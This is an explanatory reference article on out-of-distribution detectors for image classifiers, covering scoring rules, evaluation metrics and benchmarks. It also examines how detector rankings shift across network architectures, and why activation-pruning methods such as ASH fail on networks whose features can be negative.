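# How network architecture and training change out-of-distribution detection results, and whether detector rankings transfer

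## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what does it read from the network?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a rule that flags inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Most OOD research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort each picture into one of a fixed list of classes. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a classifier returns a class for any input, often with a high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a network trained on handwritten digits was given random noise and assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

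*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) mentions a food-sorting line as a practical case. If a network trained to recognize forty kinds of vegetable is given an image of a peanut, it will label the peanut as one of the forty. A detector should flag the peanut before anyone acts on that label, so that the line stops or a worker checks it. It should also let ordinary carrots through, because frequent false alarms would make the line useless.

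In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data and belong to classes the network was trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from outside that source, and in this literature they are usually images of classes the network was not trained on. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies the definition strictly, counting an image as OOD only if no object from a training class appears anywhere in it, including the background, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a network trained to recognize dogs.

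The detectors in this report are post-hoc, which means they apply a scoring rule to an already trained network. They don't change the network's weights or accuracy, and most need no examples of out-of-distribution inputs, which the operator can rarely list in advance.

### Where a detector taps the network

A standard classifier has two parts. An encoder turns the image x into a vector of numbers h(x), the penultimate features. A linear head then turns this vector into one raw score per class, the logits:

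ℓ = Wh(x) + b

Here W is a matrix with one row of weights per class and b is a vector of constants. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

A detector can read from this chain at several points. Logit-based detectors use only ℓ or p. Feature-based detectors use h, or the outputs of earlier layers inside the encoder. Bitterwolf and colleagues also count rules that combine h with the head as feature-based, while Krumpl and colleagues put them in a separate "hybrid" class. Every detector computes a single score S(x), by convention higher for familiar inputs, and accepts the input if S(x) reaches a threshold.

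Whether a detector reads features or logits matters because the head discards information. Most of these methods were developed on ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and, for the usual 1,000-class task, 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space therefore have no effect on any logit. An unusual image may move the feature vector h far along one of these directions, and a detector that uses only logits will miss that change.

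### Scores from the logits

The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

The idea is that a network tends to spread its probability more widely over the classes when the input is unfamiliar. The 91% above shows that the probability alone is a poor measure of confidence, but it can still separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if the familiar ones score even higher.

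The maximum logit skips the softmax step:

MaxLogit(x) = maxᵢ ℓᵢ

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pools all the logits:

Energy(x) = log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The energy score is strictly the negative of the energy, so a high score means a familiar input. The largest logits dominate the sum of exponentiated logits used to compute it, so the score behaves like a smoothed maximum logit. Training on labelled images tends to raise the score for inputs like the training data.

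The three scores are related by log MSP = MaxLogit − Energy. Familiar inputs tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high energy score, and the subtraction cancels much of this shared increase. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the same MSP as logits of 12, 8 and 7, 0.976, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but their energy scores are 5.02 and 12.02. Liu and colleagues show the same effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes. One CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

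### Scores from the features

Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the nearest class, in units that take account of how the training features spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μᵢ of each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes. The score is

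Maha(x) = −minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. A deviation of 2 along a direction with a variance of 4 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation along a direction with a variance of 0.25 adds 16.

The method models the features h of each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by citing the known result that if features follow such Gaussians, the probability of each class given h has exactly the softmax form, because the term quadratic in h is the same for every class and cancels. The converse does not hold, since a softmax classifier can be accurate on features that are far from Gaussian. How well the assumption fits also differs between networks.

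Their full method also changed the input image slightly and combined scores from several layers. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain score detected 54.5% of the house-number images, compared with 32.5% for MSP. Adding both steps raised this to 96.4%. Bitterwolf and colleagues test the plain score on penultimate features, so a weak result for "Mahalanobis" in such a comparison doesn't show how well the full 2018 method works. A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which removes the effect of features that make an input unusual for every class.

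K-nearest neighbours (KNN) drops the Gaussian assumption. In the version set out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the detector scales every feature vector to length one, z = h/‖h‖, and finds the distance from the test image to its k-th closest training image:

KNN(x) = −‖z − zₖ‖

An input in a sparse part of feature space has distant neighbours and a low score. Bitterwolf and colleagues use k = 1,000 on the 1,000-class task. The scaling step removes the length of h, so the score depends only on the direction of h. The operator has to store features from the training set.

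Other detectors mix sources of information:

- ViM (virtual-logit matching) finds the subspace that holds most of the variation in the training features and measures the residual, the part of h that sticks out of it. It adds this residual to the logits as an extra "none of these" class.
- GRAM compares feature statistics from many layers, shallow to deep, with those of the training data.
- Activation shaping edits h before the head turns it into logits, then usually computes the energy score. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the whole family as a choice of one function f, with logits Wf(h) + b. ReAct clips large features, ASH prunes and rescales them, and SCALE rescales them.

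### Two measures of success

Detectors score inputs on different scales, so comparing them requires a measure that depends only on how each one ranks inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

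Suppose five ID inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five OOD inputs have scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ID inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all five OOD inputs, those at 0.7 and 0.6 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three. The ID input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the threshold must accept all of them, which puts it at 0.4. The OOD inputs at 0.75 and 0.5 are then accepted too, and FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring ID inputs, while AUROC averages over all inputs. If the weakest ID input had scored 0.55 instead of 0.4, FPR95 would halve to 20%, but AUROC would rise only from 84% to 88%.

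FPR95 and AUROC can also disagree on real data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On one of the six sets, images of textures, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP but a worse AUROC.

FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive, so figures from the two conventions do not belong in one table. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, as above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as positive. AUROC is the same either way, but under the second convention FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, catching all five OOD inputs also wrongly flags the ID inputs at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an FPR95 of 60%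 instead of 40%.

### The benchmarks

Most large comparisons use ImageNet-1K as ID data. It has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchenware. The OOD images come from other collections, and researchers call them near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they do not.

OpenOOD v1.5 is a shared code base and leaderboard covering about 40 methods. Its near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection) and NINCO. Its far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define "near" by meaning because ImageNet has so many varied classes, so they sorted the sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

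Their results for ResNet-50 give an idea of what a ranking looks like. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Detector | What it reads | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | edited features, then logits | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| ReAct | edited features, then logits | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | penultimate features | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Maximum logit | logits | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| MSP | probabilities | 76.0 | 85.2 |
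| Energy | logits | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ViM | features and logits | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| KNN | penultimate features | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| GRAM | features from many layers | 61.7 | 79.7 |
| Mahalanobis | penultimate features | 55.4 | 74.3 |

Only 2.3 points separate the top six detectors in the near-OOD column. The order changes in the far-OOD column, where ViM moves from seventh place to third. The table has no error bars because the ImageNet figures come from a single set of trained weights. Zhang and colleagues repeated training three times on their smaller benchmarks but not on ImageNet.

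The test images are another source of doubt, because many of them show an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet and found that the share was 59.5% in Places, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, compared with 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in iNaturalist. For example, an image labelled "hayfield" contains hay, which is an ImageNet class. If a good network recognises the hay and the detector accepts the image, this counts as an error. A weaker network that misses the hay is scored as correct when the image is rejected. The contamination also distorts comparisons between detectors. When the team removed the contaminated images from four sets, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer improved more than MSP on all four.

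Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 hand-checked images in 64 classes. They compute FPR95 for each class and average the results, so that large classes don't dominate the score. Some classes are very hard even for the best pairing of network and detector in their study, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, which accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. Networks often confuse these seals with ImageNet's sea lions.

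The photographs come with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 synthetic images of one simple kind, such as all black, all white, striped, or one of several sorts of noise. A blocked lens or a failed camera could produce similar images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Several detectors that do well on photographs fail more than one test, even though the tests should be easy.

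### The networks

Five families of network recur in the comparisons.

- VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a few fully connected ones.
- ResNet is also convolutional, with shortcuts that carry a block's input around it and add it to the output. The shortcuts make deeper stacks trainable. The number in ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 counts the layers.
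- The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and relates them by attention, an operation that updates each patch with a weighted mix of information from all the others.
- Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer.
- MLP-Mixer starts from patches too, but mixes information across them with ordinary fully connected layers, without convolution or attention.

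All five end in a linear head, so every formula above can run on any of them, but the inputs to the formulas differ. For instance, the base-size ViT has 768 features, while ResNet-50 has 2,048. A thousand logits computed from 768 features generally determine those features completely, so the ViT has no equivalent of the feature directions that ResNet-50's head ignores.

Lee and colleagues presented Mahalanobis distance as applicable to "any pre-trained softmax neural classifier" and tested it on ResNet and DenseNet, both convolutional. Liu and colleagues presented the energy score as applicable to "any pre-trained neural network" and reported their main results on WideResNet, a wider ResNet. Krumpl and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as the de facto standard for testing post-hoc detectors at large scale. Mahalanobis distance and the energy score can both be computed on any pre-trained classifier.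 But an engineer who installs the detector from the top row of the table above on a Swin transformer also assumes that a post-hoc detector developed on one network keeps its rank on others, which those experiments did not test.

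## Does the ranking of detectors survive a change of architecture?

The ranking of detectors usually holds between similar networks, but it can nearly reverse between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The clearest evidence is from 2024, when Zhao and colleagues ran ten existing detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, the small convolutional network MobileNetV2, and two sizes each of ViT, Swin and MLP-Mixer. They tested each detector-classifier pair on eight OOD sets, from wildlife photographs to handwritten digits, and averaged the results.

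Some of the ten detectors have not been described yet. ODIN raises the softmax temperature and can slightly alter the input, but with the ImageNet settings used in this test it gives the same results as the maximum logit. DICE keeps only the most influential weights of the linear head. BFAct reduces large features smoothly, whereas ReAct clips them. VRA-P clips large features and sets small ones to zero. ASH has three variants, P, B and S, which all prune small features but treat the remaining ones differently.

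The table gives average AUROC in percent on two of the eight networks, with rank 1 as the best.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | Rank | ViT-B/16 | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 90.25 | 1 | 18.52 | 10 | −9 |
| ASH-B | 88.62 | 2 | 46.68 | 7 | −5 |
| VRA-P | 88.58 | 3 | 35.66 | 8 | −5 |
| ReAct | 86.54 | 4 | 76.86 | 3 | 1 |
| BFAct | 86.01 | 5 | 80.16 | 1 | 4 |
| DICE | 83.64 | 6 | 71.32 | 5 | 1 |
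| ASH-P | 83.00 | 7 | 21.17 | 9 | −2 |
| Energy | 81.01 | 8 | 67.65 | 6 | 2 |
| ODIN (maximum logit) | 80.92 | 9 | 72.60 | 4 | 5 |
| MSP | 76.26 | 10 | 77.40 | 2 | 8 |

MSP's AUROC barely changes, but MSP climbs from last place to second because nearly all the other detectors' AUROCs fall. ASH-S drops from first to last. Its average AUROC on the ViT is far below the 50% of random guessing, with an OOD image scoring higher than an ID image in about 81% of pairs. On the iNaturalist photographs alone, its AUROC is 97.87% with ResNet-50 and 6.71% with the ViT. Flipping the sign of the score would raise the ViT average to 81.5%, higher than any of the ten detectors, but an operator with no OOD examples could not know that the sign needed flipping. ASH grew out of work on networks whose features, unlike a transformer's, are never negative.

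### How strong is the reversal?

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the change. It is 1 if two networks put the detectors in the same order, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With n detectors and a difference in rank d for each, and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences in the table add up to 246, so ρ = 1 − 1476/990 ≈ −0.49. This rank correlation and the others below are this reference's own calculations. Zhao and colleagues publish the AUROC figures but no rank correlations.

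A correlation of −0.49 from ten detectors is weak evidence about detectors in general. Significance at the usual 5% level would require about ±0.65, and the ten are not independent, since three of them are versions of ASH. The reversal also appears when the detectors are ranked by FPR95 instead of AUROC, with a correlation of −0.70. But it depends on the four detectors that prune features (the three ASH variants and VRA-P). Among the other six, the AUROC ranks have a correlation of 0.14, so the order is no longer reversed, but a detector's rank on ResNet-50 still barely predicts its rank on the ViT.

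With the other six networks included, rankings do carry over between some pairs. ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 agree almost perfectly (0.98), so a researcher who tested only on those two would have seen a very stable ranking. Any two of the four transformers reach at least 0.94. ResNet-50 and the smaller MLP-Mixer disagree even more than ResNet-50 and the ViT (−0.78). The two Mixers agree only moderately (0.54), mostly because of ASH-B, which ranks ninth on the smaller one with an AUROC of 21.7% and first on the larger one with 83.2%.

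ReAct has the highest average of the ten detectors across all eight networks, at 81.3%, and ASH-S ranks ninth, at 38.3%. Zhao and colleagues propose their own shaping method, which learns its curve from in-distribution data. It averages 83.2%, but does worse than ASH-S on ResNet-50 and worse than MSP on both Mixers.

The team took each detector's settings from its original paper, and those settings usually suit that paper's benchmarks and networks. VRA-P, for instance, applies fixed cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.0 to feature values whatever the network. The table therefore shows only how the detectors perform with their published settings, and retuning might improve some of them. None of the ten detectors is distance-based, so the results also don't cover Mahalanobis distance, KNN or ViM.

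The same study also gives reason not to generalize from the table to all transformers. On a ViT fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, ASH-S reaches an AUROC of 91.1%, which is below the energy score's 97.2% but far above chance. ReAct reaches 97.3% on that ViT but only 76.5% on a convolutional DenseNet.

### Earlier checks

Researchers had been finding such changes for several years. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (Song, Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) tested six detectors with CIFAR-10 as ID data, then replaced the WideResNet classifier with a DenseNet. Four of the six detectors use the classifier. ODIN and Mahalanobis distance use an existing network to score images, while Outlier Exposure and Network Agnostophobia train the network on example outliers. On handwritten digits, ODIN went from the worst FPR95 of the four (28.2%) to the best (6.0%). Outlier Exposure rejected all the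 Gaussian noise images with the WideResNet but accepted 99.5% of them with the DenseNet.

The order was much steadier on photographs. The four detectors ranked the same on both networks for two of the three photographic sets, and only the bottom two changed places on the third. Both classifiers are convolutional, so this result fits the close agreement between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Song and colleagues recommended that researchers check detectors across architectures, and their results suggest the check should include more than photographs.

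Two years later, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) published a much larger survey, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. They ran nine detectors on 45 classifiers and concluded that the choice of network should count as part of the detection method. KNN had an average error rate of 24.8% on SENet154, a large convolutional network, and 69.2% on ResNet-50. ViM had the lowest error rate of the nine on a Swin transformer, at 25.7%, but its error rate on VGG19 was 68.3%. MSP had the lowest error rate on VGG19, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2.

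MSP did well partly because of how the team measured error. Their measure, DER99, first sets the threshold to accept 99% of the training images that the network classifies correctly. It then counts two kinds of mistake on the test images: rejecting an image that the network labels correctly, and accepting one that it labels wrongly. The detector should therefore reject a misclassified photograph of a dog, even though the photograph is ID by the usual definition. MSP suits this task because networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong. On ResNet-50, MSP's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than that of GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified ones did.

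The ranking also depends on the threshold. If the threshold accepts 95% of the correctly classified training images instead of 99%, ReAct overtakes MSP on both VGG19 and ResNet-50. On a ViT, MSP came eighth of nine on DER99, though it was less than three points behind the leader. The swings in KNN and ViM are far too large for such details to explain, so the survey is better evidence that rankings change with the network than that MSP is the detector to use.

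In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared eleven detectors on the cleaner OOD images of NINCO, using 26 classifiers plus two networks without any ImageNet training. In a count from their results, the energy score had a lower mean FPR95 than MSP on 11 of the 26 classifiers, KNN on 10, Mahalanobis distance on 15 and relative Mahalanobis distance on 22. Two detectors that compare the direction of the feature vector with the class means did so on 23 each. Most of the detectors thus did better than MSP, the 2016 baseline, on some networks and worse on others.

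Mahalanobis distance's performance varies widely across models. With a pretrained ViT, the study's best pairing, its mean FPR95 was 27.5%. With ResNet-50, it accepted 85.9% of the OOD images, 13 points more than MSP. In the synthetic unit tests, it accepted none of the all-black images with the pretrained ViT and all of them with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose designers borrowed many features from Swin.

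### Do modern networks agree?

The benchmark in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) may give a steadier ranking. Its OOD set comes from labelling errors in ImageNet itself. An earlier re-annotation project had left 2,597 of the 50,000 validation images without any ImageNet class. The team's annotators examined each one and kept the 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the ID images, so differences in style or resolution give a detector little help.

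The team ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers: ResNet-50, a ViT, SwinV2, two generations of ConvNeXt, and three large networks pretrained on unlabeled images (EVA02, DINOv2 and DINOv3). On all eight, a Mahalanobis-family score had the lowest FPR95 or was within 2.3 points of the lowest. In a wider set of 30 classifiers that includes these eight, a member of the family had the lowest FPR95 on 24.

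The family has four members: plain and relative Mahalanobis distance, and a version of each, marked "++", that first scales the features to length one. The best of the four may differ between networks, and an engineer could not identify it without OOD examples. In the detailed results, however, relative Mahalanobis++ alone stays within 2.3 points of the best detector on all eight networks. Plain Mahalanobis distance is much less reliable. It ranks second on the ViT, but on DINOv3 it accepts 93.0% of the OOD images, more than any other detector except ASH-S, while relative Mahalanobis++ accepts 64.4%.

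So there is a fairly stable leader, but below it the order still changes a great deal. NAC, a detector based on how often neurons reach particular levels of activity, is the best of the 21 on SwinV2 and second to last on ResNet-50. SCALE is fifth on the ViT and second to last on SwinV2. Rank correlations over all 21 detectors, by FPR95, show the same thing:

| Pair of networks | Rank correlation |
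|---|---|
| SwinV2 and ConvNeXt | 0.86 |
| ViT and ConvNeXt | 0.55 |
| ViT and SwinV2 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 and ViT | 0.28 |

The detector ranking on SwinV2 is much closer to the ranking on a convolutional network than to the ranking on the other transformer. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the rankings on the ViTs and Swins were almost identical. The two studies used different detectors, and much of the earlier agreement came from the pruning methods, which ranked at the bottom on every transformer. When the comparison includes distance-based detectors, whether networks are transformers or convolutional is a poor predictor of how similar their rankings will be.

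With 655 images, an FPR95 near 65% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the two best detectors on each network differ by about that much or less. Rozumnyi and colleagues caution against treating the order at the top as settled. Chance is less likely to explain a correlation as low as 0.37. When the team drew random subsets of 655 images from 14 larger OOD sets, the ranking of the 21 detectors on a subset had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking on the full set.

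The larger gap in the evidence is that the full grid of 21 detectors and eight networks covers only one dataset, and a very hard one. Even the best pairing accepts 64.4% of that dataset's images as in-distribution, so the Mahalanobis family ranks first among detectors that all perform poorly. On easier sets the winner can be different. With EVA02, a member of the family has the lowest FPR95 on 7 of the 14 other sets, but ViM wins on iNaturalist, the nearest-neighbour method NNGuide on Places, and ReAct on a set of leftover ImageNet classes. In the 2023 comparison, plain and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one of the unit tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. The benchmark has no images like the all-black or striped ones in those tests, so it doesn't show whether the "++" versions would pass them.

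### Architecture or checkpoint?

All the ImageNet comparisons above use public checkpoints, which differ in more than architecture. In the 2026 benchmark, ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and was trained only on ImageNet-1K. DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images without labels, then given a new linear head while the rest of the network stayed frozen. If the ranking of detectors differs between two such networks, the cause could be the architecture, the pretraining data, the training recipe or the size.

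Some checkpoints come in matched pairs, with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining, which helps separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. The next table shows mean FPR95 on NINCO, in percent, from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| Network | ImageNet-21K pretraining | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | no | 69.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
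| SwinV2 | no | 69.9 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 60.0 |
| ConvNeXt | no | 64.7 | 89.1 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
| ViT | yes | 51.9 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 |
| SwinV2 | yes | 51.1 | 40.0 | 62.8 | 53.8 |
| ConvNeXt | yes | 47.2 | 43.3 | 49.6 | 42.4 |

Without the extra pretraining, relative Mahalanobis distance is the best of these four detectors on all three architectures. With it, the best detector depends on the architecture. Mahalanobis distance is best on the ViT but worst on SwinV2, where the energy score is best. On ConvNeXt, the extra pretraining moves the energy score from 24 points worse than MSP to 4 points better. Comparing only the three pretrained networks would make the differences in ranking seem to come entirely from architecture, when much of the difference appears only in combination with pretraining.

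The newer benchmark has seven matched pairs, and ImageNet-21K pretraining lowers the best FPR95 in every one, by 4.7 points on average. The reduction is 10.7 points for the ViT. The ViT, SwinV2 and ConvNeXt checkpoints without that pretraining differ by less than 4 points. The matched pairs are not perfect controls, because developers may change the training schedule or the image resolution along with the data.

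Results from two sets of ResNet-50 weights suggest that the training recipe can matter as much as pretraining. ReAct ranked fourth of ten detectors in the 2024 experiment, which used weights from the PyTorch library. With weights from another library, timm, it ranked last of eleven in the NINCO comparison, where it accepted 97.4% of the OOD images, and last of 21 in the study by Rozumnyi and colleagues. The OOD images differ between these studies, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference in ranking, because OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO in its near-OOD score and still ranks ReAct above MSP on its own ResNet-50.

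## Why do methods that edit activations fail on transformers?

Only some of these methods fail on transformers. On the ViT in the 2024 ImageNet comparison, ASH-S did far worse than random guessing, but ReAct beat the plain energy score. ReAct lowers only the largest features, while ASH-S discards all but the largest. On a transformer, the discarded features include the negative ones, which can hold much of the evidence for a class.

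### How the edits work

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) is based on the observation that, in a ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs produce a similar average value in every penultimate feature, while OOD images produce very high values in a few features. These high values raise the logits, which brings the image's energy score closer to that of ID images. ReAct replaces each feature value z with min(z, c), where c is usually the 90th percentile of feature values on ID data. For the paper's ResNet-50, c is 1.0, so the features (0, 0.2, 0.3, 4.5) become (0, 0.2, 0.3, 1).

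With iNaturalist as the OOD set, clipping reduced FPR95 from 55.7% to 20.4%. The effect depends heavily on the cut-off. Averaged over four OOD sets, FPR95 was 58.4% without clipping, 31.4% with clipping at the 90th percentile, and 74.6% with clipping at the 65th.

ASH-S changes nearly every feature. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as follows:

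1. Find the p-th percentile of the input's own features (p = 90 for ImageNet).
2. Add up all the features to get s1.
3. Set every feature below the percentile to zero, and add up the remaining ones to get s2.
4. Multiply the remaining features by exp(s1/s2), then compute the logits and the energy score.

ASH-P prunes without the multiplication. SCALE, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, computes the same factor but applies it to all the features and prunes none.

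The factor is larger when the total is spread more evenly over the features. Suppose ASH-S keeps one feature out of four. For the features (0, 0.2, 0.3, 4.5), s1 is 5 and s2 is 4.5, so the factor is exp(5/4.5), about 3.0. The features (1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4) also add up to 5, but s2 is 1.4, so the factor is about 36. Xu and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 the ratio s1/s2 tends to be larger for ID images, so multiplying by the factor raises their energy scores more than those of OOD images.

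All this relies on features like ResNet-50's. They come after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so they are never negative and s2 can never exceed s1. Many are zero or close to it, and a few large ones make up much of the total, so a small feature contributes little. Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH only on ResNet, MobileNet and DenseNet, which all have such features.

### The scaling factor on signed features

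ViT and Swin end with LayerNorm, which centres the features around zero, so many of them are negative. If the features are (−2, −1.5, 1, 1.5) and ASH-S again keeps only the largest, s1 is −1, s2 is 1.5, and the factor is exp(−1/1.5), or about 0.5. ASH-S therefore halves the remaining feature instead of amplifying it. If the first feature were −1 instead of −2, s1 would be 0 and the factor would be 1, though the features would be about as evenly spread as before. The ratio now depends mostly on how much the positive and negative values cancel.

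ASH-B, the third variant, replaces each remaining feature with s1 divided by the number of remaining features. Djurisic and colleagues describe this value as a positive constant, but in the example it is −1.

In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) measured the ratio on real networks. On ResNet-50 it is clearly larger for ID images than for OOD images. On a ViT and a Swin it no longer separates the two, and can even be larger for OOD images. They repaired SCALE by taking absolute values before choosing and adding up the features, which gives 6/2 = 3 in the example.

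| Network | Energy | SCALE | SCALE with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 68.3 | 81.6 |
| SwinV2-B | 72.8 | 51.2 | 81.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 66.6 | 50.8 | 80.9 |
| DeiT3-B | 77.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

The figures are average AUROC in percent over five OOD sets. The last two columns differ only in how the ratio is calculated, so the improvement is good evidence that cancellation harms SCALE on the first three networks. EfficientNet is convolutional, but its features can be negative too. But on DeiT3, a ViT with a different training recipe, the original SCALE already beats energy, and the repair leaves its AUROC unchanged.

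But cancellation can't explain why ASH-S has an AUROC of 22.9% on the ViT. SCALE uses the faulty factor and loses only about 4 points relative to energy in the same test.

### Pruning does most of the damage

The 2024 comparison did not establish whether retuned settings would prevent the collapse. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tuned the editing methods for each network on a held-out OOD set and reported the best configuration. The table shows average AUROC in percent. The first three networks classify ImageNet, and the last classifies CIFAR-10.

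| Method | Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | none | 84.0 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 90.0 |
| ReAct | clips | 87.2 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 89.3 |
| SCALE | scales | 90.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 85.2 |
| ASH-P | prunes | 85.4 | 16.9 | 22.3 | 89.5 |
| ASH-S | prunes and scales | 89.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 82.9 |

Tuning does not stop ASH from failing on the ViT. ASH-P has no scaling factor, yet it does as badly as ASH-S, so pruning must be the main cause. The tuning search evidently left out very light pruning, because ASH-P with a percentile near zero is almost the same as the energy score, which reaches 72.4%. Pruning that lightly would avoid the failure, but ASH would then have almost no effect.

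The way Zhao and colleagues break down the maximum logit helps explain the damage. Leaving aside the constant b, the largest logit is a sum of one contribution per feature:

ℓmax = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i, and wᵢ is its weight for the predicted class. A negative feature with a negative weight increases the logit. Suppose the weights are (−1, −1, 0.5, 0.5). The ResNet-like features (0, 0.2, 0.3, 4.5) give a logit of 2.20, and pruning all but the largest feature changes it only to 2.25. The signed features (−2, −1.5, 1, 1.5) give a logit of 4.75, of which the two negative features contribute 3.5. The same pruning keeps only the feature with value 1.5 and reduces the logit to 0.75.

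Losing that evidence could push AUROC down towards 50%, but not to 22%. For AUROC to fall that low, the remaining features must usually give OOD images higher scores than ID images. Kim and colleagues found that on networks with signed features, OOD images produce more extreme positive and negative values than ID images. Pruning keeps only the positive extremes, which probably gives many OOD images the higher energy score. This is an untested inference from separate findings, but the results for ReAct and VRA-P fit it. ReAct trims the positive extremes, keeps the negative features and does better than the plain energy score. VRA-P also trims the positive extremes, but it sets everything below 0.5 to zero, including the negative features, and it did worse than random guessing on the ViT in the 2024 comparison.

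### Transformers are not the only networks affected

ASH-S does almost as badly on ConvNeXt-B as on the ViT. ConvNeXt-B is convolutional, but it has no ReLU before its linear head, so its features can be negative. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, eight of which have features that can be negative. Whether a model's features can be negative is therefore a better warning that these methods will fail than whether it is a transformer.

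Even so, detection performance does not always collapse when features are signed. On Zhao and colleagues' ViT fine-tuned for CIFAR-10, ASH-S discards 95% of the features, yet its AUROC is only about 6 points lower than plain energy's, and ASH-P's is about 2 points lower. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ASH-S is less than 5 points below energy. A few large features may be enough to identify a class when there are only 10 or 100 classes, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

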